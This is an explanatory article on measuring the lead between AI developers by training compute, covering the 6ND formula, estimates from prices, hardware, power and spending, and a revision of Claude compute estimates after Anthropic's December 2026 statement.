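# Training compute gaps as a measure of lead between AI developers

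## What training compute is and how it became a measure of lead

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so analysts use training compute to compare the companies that build them. They estimate the training compute of the leading company's model and of a rival's, then convert the ratio into time. For example, if the leader used four times as much compute and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the rival is about a year behind. Analysts can do this without access to either company, which is much of the method's appeal. Its weakness is that it measures an input to training, while people who ask about a lead usually want to know how capable the models are.

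### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, one A100 would need around a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest models of 2023. Companies reach that total by running thousands of chips in parallel for months.

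A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the usual approximation of training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

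Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good answers, tune it to human preferences, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions to problems in areas like mathematics and coding.

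For years the second stage, post-training, added little to the total. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute and recommended that regulators leave it out. That advice is now out of date, because a count that stops at pretraining can miss a sizeable part of the compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, places the change in about September 2024, when new methods for training "reasoning" models made it worthwhile to use far more compute on post-training. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months.

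### How performance depends on compute

Training compute is useful for comparing developers only if performance depends on it in a regular way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that it does. The researchers trained models ranging from just 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text held back from training. As parameters, data and compute grew together, the loss fell along a smooth, predictable curve. Each tenfold increase in efficiently used compute reduced it by about 11%. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of forty had only a slight effect. This meant that outsiders might be able to use total compute as a stand-in for many design choices that companies keep secret.

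Comparing developers by compute assumes that they use it about equally well, since the same amount of compute can produce models of clearly different quality. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a quarter as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

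Developers also depart from the best split between parameters and training data on purpose. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. As van Duijn and colleagues note, Meta trained the smallest of its Llama 3 models on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheap to run once customers use it. Some of the training compute therefore went toward lowering running costs, which a comparison of capability does not measure.

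People use models for their capabilities rather than for low loss, and capability is only loosely related to training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that models trained with less than about 10^24 FLOP mostly did little better than chance, and that above this level each tenfold increase in compute added around 12 percentage points. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the June 2023 version scored 33%. Ten months later, Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 38% with well under half the compute, so the release date plainly mattered as well as the size of the training run.

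### One run, a year of research, a stock of chips

The claim "OpenAI has ten times the compute" could refer to any of three quantities. The first is the compute used in the final training run of a released model. The second is the developer's R&D compute over a year, which also includes experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. The third and broadest is all the chips the developer owns or rents, including those used to answer customers' queries.

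A developer's total compute, its R&D compute and the compute it uses in a single training run can differ widely. In an invented example, Developer A has 1.2 million chips and many customers, and uses 500,000 chips for research and training. Developer B has 60,000 chips and few customers, and uses 50,000 chips for research and training. Each chip completes 10^22 FLOP in a year. A spreads its R&D compute over many experiments and several models, while B puts a fifth of its R&D compute into one large run.

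| | Developer A | Developer B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | 1,200,000 | 60,000 | 20 |
| R&D compute in a year | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 |
| Final training run | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, the twofold gap is a lead of six months and the tenfold gap is a lead of about twenty months. Both figures are correct. The gap in final runs is relevant to the models the two companies sell today, and the gap in R&D compute is more relevant to what each can discover next.

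Real companies also differ in the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare them with OpenAI. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly 35 times the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year that began in the last quarter of 2024. Because MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs, OpenAI spent only about 15 times as much on them.

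Denain and Wu suggest that a follower's share might be higher because it can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. The figures are also in dollars, and a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

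The compute a company uses for final training runs can fall while its total spending on R&D compute rises. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion.

Estimates of a developer's total chip stock are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. DeepMind's range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so either company may have had more. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, which is one reason chip counts are a poor guide to the size of a developer's training runs.

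### Why analysts settled on compute

Compute had practical advantages over the alternatives. An outsider can often estimate it from a published parameter count, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. It has the same unit for every model, whereas benchmarks are replaced as models learn to solve them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can calculate it before a model exists, and that a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also tracked capability well until about 2023. OpenAI multiplied training compute by around 100 with each whole-number generation of GPT, and each generation was plainly better than the last.

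A small research field has developed to measure and forecast training compute. Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems dating back to 1950, with estimates of training compute where it can make them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has projected frontier training compute and its cost into the 2040s. It expects rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also expects capabilities to spread quickly after they are first reached, as they become cheap to reproduce.

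Regulators adopted compute for a different purpose, as a simple filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter, since compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and even more so for the harm it might cause.

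Forecasters then began to use these thresholds, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many models would exceed such thresholds by 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. This assumes that investment in the largest training run keeps growing about threefold a year.

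One advantage of compute, that outsiders can estimate it, has since weakened, especially for the companies that matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found compute estimates for all 35 whose weights are open to download, but none for 19 of the 27 closed systems. Most of the leading American models are closed, so comparing an American leader with a Chinese follower often means comparing a guess with a fairly reliable estimate.

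Training compute has also become less closely tied to capability. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those runs produced models that were not clearly the best. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

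### What a lead can mean

People describe a lead as a ratio (four times the compute), as a time (a year ahead) or as a difference in capability, for instance in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. One of these can change while another stays the same. Suppose the leader always has four times the follower's compute. That is a one-year lead if compute grows fourfold a year, but a two-year lead if growth slows to twofold. The difference in loss tends to shrink as both companies use more compute, because each tenfold increase removes 11% of the remaining loss, which is smaller each time.

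Researchers disagree about whether the difference in useful capability also shrinks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines this for expensive proprietary models and cheaper open ones. Its authors had argued in earlier theoretical work that the gap could close, even against rivals whose training investment grows exponentially. If so, frontier-level capabilities would spread very widely, and a large compute lead would protect a company from competition less than its spending suggests.

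The length of a lead matters most to people who study a fast takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models such a takeoff on a scale of capability that ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as research at the level of an automated coder with the same compute. Progress to the halfway point takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three months.

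If a follower were on the same path three months behind, its systems would at first be hard to tell apart from the leader's. By the time the leader reached the end of the scale, the follower would be only halfway. These numbers come from a calibration, not from observation, and the steep rise at the end follows largely from the assumed tenfold speed-up. Still, they illustrate why a lead of weeks or months, which would be trivial in an ordinary industry, could matter in AI.

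A lead also lets a company be somewhat more cautious. In the same model, compute for safety research has to come out of capability research or customer services. A company that moves compute from capability research to safety slows down, and if it is only a few weeks ahead, a rival soon passes it. Research compute drives progress in the model, so the size of the last training run is at best an indirect sign of who will be ahead during a takeoff.

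To estimate a lead from training compute, an analyst works through five steps:

1. Estimate the training compute of each developer's best model, from what the developer discloses or, failing that, from its chips, power and spending.
2. Divide the leader's figure by the follower's, with the same kind of compute on both sides.
3. Convert the ratio into months, using the rate at which frontier training compute grows.
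4. Allow for better algorithms and data, which let a latecomer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.
5. Compare the answer with the time the follower took to match the leader's performance.

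## Estimating a training run from what the developer discloses

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on, anyone can estimate the training compute with one multiplication. Most leading developers now publish neither, so analysts infer the missing numbers from prices, hardware or test scores, and their estimates can be off by more than a factor of ten. Outsiders rarely get to check these estimates, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on the compute used to train most of its recent models, and one public estimate soon fell by a factor of four.

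### Why six operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of parameters by the numbers that represent each token. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Because these are two operations, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

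To learn from the prediction, the computer works backward through the network, from the last layer to the first, and does two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the computer needs in order to correct the layer before. Each calculation is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Together the two passes give

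C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed.

Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so neither input has to be guessed. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for the original GPT-4.

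The formula is an approximation. It omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but at the lengths usual in pretraining it adds only a few percent for a large model. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This raises the total to as much as 8 FLOP per parameter per token without improving the model, and analysts normally leave out the repeated work.

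### Sparse models, repeated data, number formats and reinforcement learning

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. N in the formula must then count only the active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* gives the ratio of active to total parameters as roughly 1 to 8 for GPT-4 and 1 to 30 for Kimi K2, an open Chinese model. Suppose a developer announces a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP if every parameter were active, 1.1 × 10^25 at GPT-4's ratio, and 3 × 10^24 at Kimi K2's, so the total parameter count alone leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of thirty.

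Tokens count toward D each time the model processes them. Three passes through 5 trillion tokens make D 15 trillion. But a model usually learns less from a text on the third pass than on the first, so the same number of FLOP improves the model less. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) therefore treats training with unlimited data and training with limited data separately.

Number formats cause a subtler problem. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (BF16) or less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8). An operation in either format counts as one FLOP, but most recent chips perform about twice as many per second in FP8. A developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 can therefore perform about twice as many FLOP in the same time on the same chips. The format doesn't affect 6ND, which depends only on parameters and tokens, but it matters a great deal when an analyst starts from the number of chips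 or compares one developer's FP8 total with another's BF16 total.

Reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model first generates attempts at a problem and is then trained on some of them. Generating attempts takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training on them takes the usual 6. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on half of them, generation uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training uses 6 × 10^23, for a total of 10^24. If the same model had been pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning would add about 11% to the pretraining compute.

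Outsiders seldom know how many tokens a model generated during reinforcement learning, so the compute for this stage is often a guess even when the rest of the estimate is reliable. In a joint article with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it thought the share was probably below 10%. Reinforcement learning compute has been growing much faster than pretraining compute, so it could soon make up most of the total. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens would then miss most of the compute used in the run.

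### Inferring a secret size from prices and hardware

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's parameter count, outsiders can get a rough idea of its size from its price, because the cost of processing input tokens is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $10 for the larger Claude Mythos 5. If its profit margin on Mythos 5 was at least as large, that model had at most about twice as many active parameters. The margin is the weakest part of this estimate, because outsiders have to assume it or take it from press reports. Price is also a poor guide to cost when a company sets it to win customers or ration a scarce model.

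A model's speed is also evidence of its size. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory to write each new token, so a model that answers quickly on known hardware cannot be too large. This evidence is imprecise too, because a developer can spread the model over more chips or use a small model to draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

Analysts also estimate a model's size from the memory of the machines that will serve it. Another commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* assumed that OpenAI would run a model code-named Spud on Nvidia racks with 14 to 20 terabytes of memory, and estimated that it had 6 to 7 trillion total parameters. A more compact number format would have allowed 12 to 15 trillion, but the commenter considered that too sudden a jump. The commenter guessed that Spud and Mythos each had perhaps 800 billion active parameters, or possibly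 1.2 trillion.

A parameter count is only half of 6ND. To get the other half, analysts usually assume that the developer chose the number of tokens efficiently, at some ratio r of tokens to active parameters. Then D = rN, and the formula becomes

C ≈ 6rN²

Estimated compute depends on the square of N, so if the true number of active parameters is half the guess, the true compute is a quarter of the estimate. The range from 800 billion to 1.2 trillion active parameters therefore allows a more than twofold difference in compute. The ratio r is also a guess, since developers often depart from the efficient value.

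### Imputing compute from test scores

An analyst can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores, without knowing the model's size. The analyst fits a line relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses it to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a comparison of how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere. It kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its other estimates.

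The method was defensible in that study. The aim was to measure growth in compute over several years, the 11 models were a small part of the data, and adding them did not noticeably change the result.

Using the same figures to measure a lead in capability is circular. Suppose a follower's model took 10^25 FLOP and scores 48% on a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. The leader's model scores 60%, so the analyst imputes 10^26 FLOP and concludes from the tenfold compute gap that the leader is well ahead. But that gap is just the 12-point difference converted into compute. If the leader actually used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and made up the rest with better algorithms, the analyst would miss this, because the method attributes the whole score difference to compute. Analysts also cannot use imputed figures to test whether compute predicts capability, because the imputation places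 those models on the fitted line.

The method can be far off for models trained with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, an expert-level science test, and o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 77%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 29-point gain would correspond to about 260 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's best guess was that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which uses no training compute.

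### How wide the errors are

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives its estimates one of three confidence grades. The table below applies each grade to an estimate of 10^26 FLOP and shows the resulting error in the lead inferred from compute, if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Grade | Accurate within a factor of | Range around 10^26 FLOP | Error in the lead, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
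| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | about 10 months |
| Likely | 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | about 20 months |
| Speculative | 30 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 | about 29 months |

These errors apply to the estimate for one developer, and comparing it with a second uncertain estimate widens them. Speculative figures may come from benchmark scores, leaks, partial information about hardware, or developers who mention only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Even estimates with the best grade can be off by most of a year, so a claim that one company is three months ahead needs better evidence than these estimates.

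### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post mainly about pretraining loss that also discussed training compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance benchmarks, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to revealing this.

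In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion page, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used considerably less than the limit.

However, Anthropic did not list the models below the line or give a figure for any of them. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could include its strongest models. The limit applies to released models, but Anthropic also had more capable ones in internal use. Outsiders also learn nothing about OpenAI or Google from this limit. McCandlish said that Anthropic could not see other developers' training data but believed it trained more efficiently than they did. If that is right, cutting every estimate of a closed model by the same factor would be a mistake.

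Both men were also arguing about regulation. California's and New York's frontier model laws set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic had proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. Evidence that capable models can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP supports that proposal. But McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and a false public statement about its own training runs would be risky, so there is little reason to doubt the upper limit itself.

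Kaplan attributed recent gains in capability mostly to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports the stronger claim that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this view. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

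### How one estimate came down

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. In a reply on backslashN's page, Nesov worked out what would have to change to bring the series under Anthropic's limit. Assuming smaller figures for the model accounted for most of the reduction.

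| Assumption for Opus 4.x | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilization assumed | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Hardware, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The first two rows account for the whole change in FLOP. With the old values, 6rN² is 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)², or about 3 × 10^26, and with the new ones it is 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)², or about 7.3 × 10^25. Halving the token ratio halves the compute, and cutting the model's size by less than a third roughly halves it again because N is squared.

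The other changes keep the estimate consistent with what Nesov knew about Anthropic's hardware and prices. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, so at the same price Anthropic should have earned a higher margin than the one Nesov was working from. Nesov therefore assumed that Anthropic used its chips less efficiently, which lowers the margin again. The hardware only halves while the FLOP fall fourfold because the estimate switches to BF16, a format in which each chip performs about half as many operations per second.

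The revised numbers are still guesses, because many combinations of model size, token count and number format fit under 10^26 FLOP. Nesov chose one that spread the correction over several assumptions. Nesov also had to guess which models the statement covered, and thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.0 might be. Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could all be above it. If so, Anthropic's statement provides little information about the largest Claude models, which matter most for a comparison at the frontier.

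Suppose a rival's best model took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, the rival is about 21 months behind under the old estimate for Opus, which is twelve times as large, and about nine months behind under the new one, which is three times as large. Opus is as capable as before, so the revision attributes about a year of Anthropic's apparent lead to better algorithms, data or training methods instead of compute. A rival may find these easier or harder to copy than a stock of chips.

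The estimates for several well-known models now stand as follows. Only the figure for Llama comes straight from published inputs.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6ND, from Meta's own figures |
| Grok-3 | above 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-5 | very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgment |
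| Claude Opus 4.x | about 7 × 10^25, formerly 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess, revised to fit Anthropic's limit |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Anthropic's next larger model | perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's forecast, formerly 6 × 10^27 |

Nesov also considered how much compute a follower would need to match Fable 5.0. If the model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient, a developer using those methods would need about 10^26 FLOP.

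### Which operations belong in the count

The same model can have more than one correct compute total, because even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to include. Epoch AI adds up pretraining and post-training compute and leaves out supporting work, such as generating synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the revoked US executive order did not.

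For most models the difference is probably modest, but it can be substantial. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 on a great deal of text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case. The compute used in newer practices is harder to count. The developer of Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments for post-training, with tasks, tools and grading rubrics. Other developers use models to filter or rewrite their training data. Developers also train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that existing rules exclude that compute.

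The biggest question is whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and it can become much better than its own training compute would suggest. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 5 × 10^25. The student's total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP if the analyst counts only its own training, and 3.5 × 10^26 with the teacher's included. The smaller number is the compute needed to make another student once a teacher exists, while the larger one is closer to the compute it took to reach that capability from scratch. A follower that can learn from a rival's outputs needs only the smaller amount, so counting just the student's training makes the follower look more efficient than it is.

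If a developer makes ten attempts and releases one, the other nine count only toward its R&D compute. The distinction is harder to draw when a developer keeps pretraining an old model and releases it again under a new name, as Nesov suspects both OpenAI and Anthropic do. Each new release's total then includes the compute of the earlier ones, so adding up the totals for a whole series would count the first stage several times.

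Policy researchers have begun to draft standard definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for agreements that would limit the compute AI companies spend on improving their models. Their definition errs toward counting too much, though it leaves out activities that use little compute. Counting broadly suits a limit, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work to avoid the limit. It would suit a comparison between developers less well, because counting one company's supporting work broadly makes sense only if the analyst can do the same for the other.

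Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training could have used far less compute than Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP, while much of its ability came from a run that exceeded the limit.

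## Estimating compute from chips, power and spending

When a developer keeps a model's parameter and token counts secret, analysts can estimate training compute from its hardware. They multiply the number of chips in the training run by each chip's peak speed, by utilization (the share of that speed the run achieves) and by the length of the run. Tens of thousands of chips are harder to hide than a model's design because they leave traces in suppliers' accounts, electricity use and satellite images. However, this evidence covers all the company's chips, and a training run may use only a small share of them.

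### The formula and its errors

In symbols, the method is

C ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in BF16, and the run achieves 40% of it. Training compute is then 10^5 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (1.04 × 10^7), or about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly fifty times the estimate for the original GPT-4. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

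| Input | Original value | New value | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 100,000 | 32,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 2.5 × 10^15 (BF16) | 5 × 10^15 (FP8) | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Utilization | 40% | 15% | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Length of run | 120 days | 60 days | 5.2 × 10^26 |

The number of chips used in a run is often the largest source of error in an estimate of training compute. An analyst who assumes that the run filled the whole cluster can only overestimate that number. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in late 2024 to train frontier models, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000.

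Mistakes about peak speed are simpler and usually change the estimate by a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents and compares them by their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying such a count by that speed to estimate a BF16 run gives twice the right answer. Chipmakers also advertise speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the multiplications and doubles the figure again, but developers rarely train large models that way.

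Utilization depends on the stage of training. For the Chinese developers they studied, Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% in pretraining and much less in reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time generating text and the chips often wait for data from memory. They were unsure how much less, giving 5 to 20% in the main text of their article and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 5%, the example run would reach only 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who assumes 40% utilization for a large cluster that is busy for months could therefore greatly overestimate the compute used if reinforcement learning took up much of that time.

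Errors in the four inputs multiply because the inputs are multiplied together. If each input could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the estimate will typically be off by a factor of a little over two. If all four errors are in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about five.

When a developer discloses enough, analysts can check the hardware formula against the 6ND method. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, and the model's parameter and token counts imply 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization in BF16, that many chips would need about 70 days. A reported training time far from this would mean one of the inputs was wrong.

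### Counting the chips

The most direct evidence is a company's own statement. xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, has said enough about its Colossus data centers in Memphis for Epoch AI to treat the chip counts as well grounded. The first 100,000 chips were running in September 2024, and Colossus 1 had 230,000 by the end of 2025. But a site's chip count doesn't show who uses the chips. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so an analyst who still counted those chips as SpaceXAI's would be crediting them to the wrong developer.

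For companies that disclose less, analysts start from chip sales. Epoch AI uses the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report to estimate how many chips each large buyer owns. Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them were installed and running, and that Google DeepMind used 46% of those, or the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s. The 46% figure is the weakest. Google has disclosed that about half its AI compute served its cloud business, but that half includes some of DeepMind's work, and the rest includes systems for advertising and search. Epoch AI says its estimate involves significant guesswork.

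Installation time matters because chip sales grow so quickly that a large share of chips is always new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. About 16 million of these were running at that date if chips take three months to install, but only 12 million if they take six. Actual delays vary. In early 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported delays of about three months, and later that year it reported delays of only weeks. Overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months.

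Electrical power is a better guide when a company discloses it. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and supporting equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is roughly two and a half times as fast, so the same power could run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, assuming its chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling each year.

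"Power" is also ambiguous. It can mean the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole site, including cooling, and the whole-site figure is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole site, its total could be little more than a million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker still. Its figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity.

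Satellite images help date construction. They show buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, which limit how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI used them to judge that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. SpaceX's filings left the timing open. Images cannot show what the chips are computing or for whom.

### Dividing spending by a rental price

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their spending also offers a way to count them. The calculation is

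chips ≈ yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Spending was rising fast, so Epoch AI estimated that by the end of the year the company was spending at a yearly rate of $3.6 billion. At $1.95 an hour, that would rent about 209,000 H100 equivalents. The $2.5 billion would rent only 146,000 at the same price, so an analyst estimating the number at a given date has to allow for growth during the year.

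Epoch AI tested its spending-based method on OpenAI, for which power figures provide a second estimate. The two estimates for the end of 2025 are close, at 1.64 million from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 506,000, about a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000.

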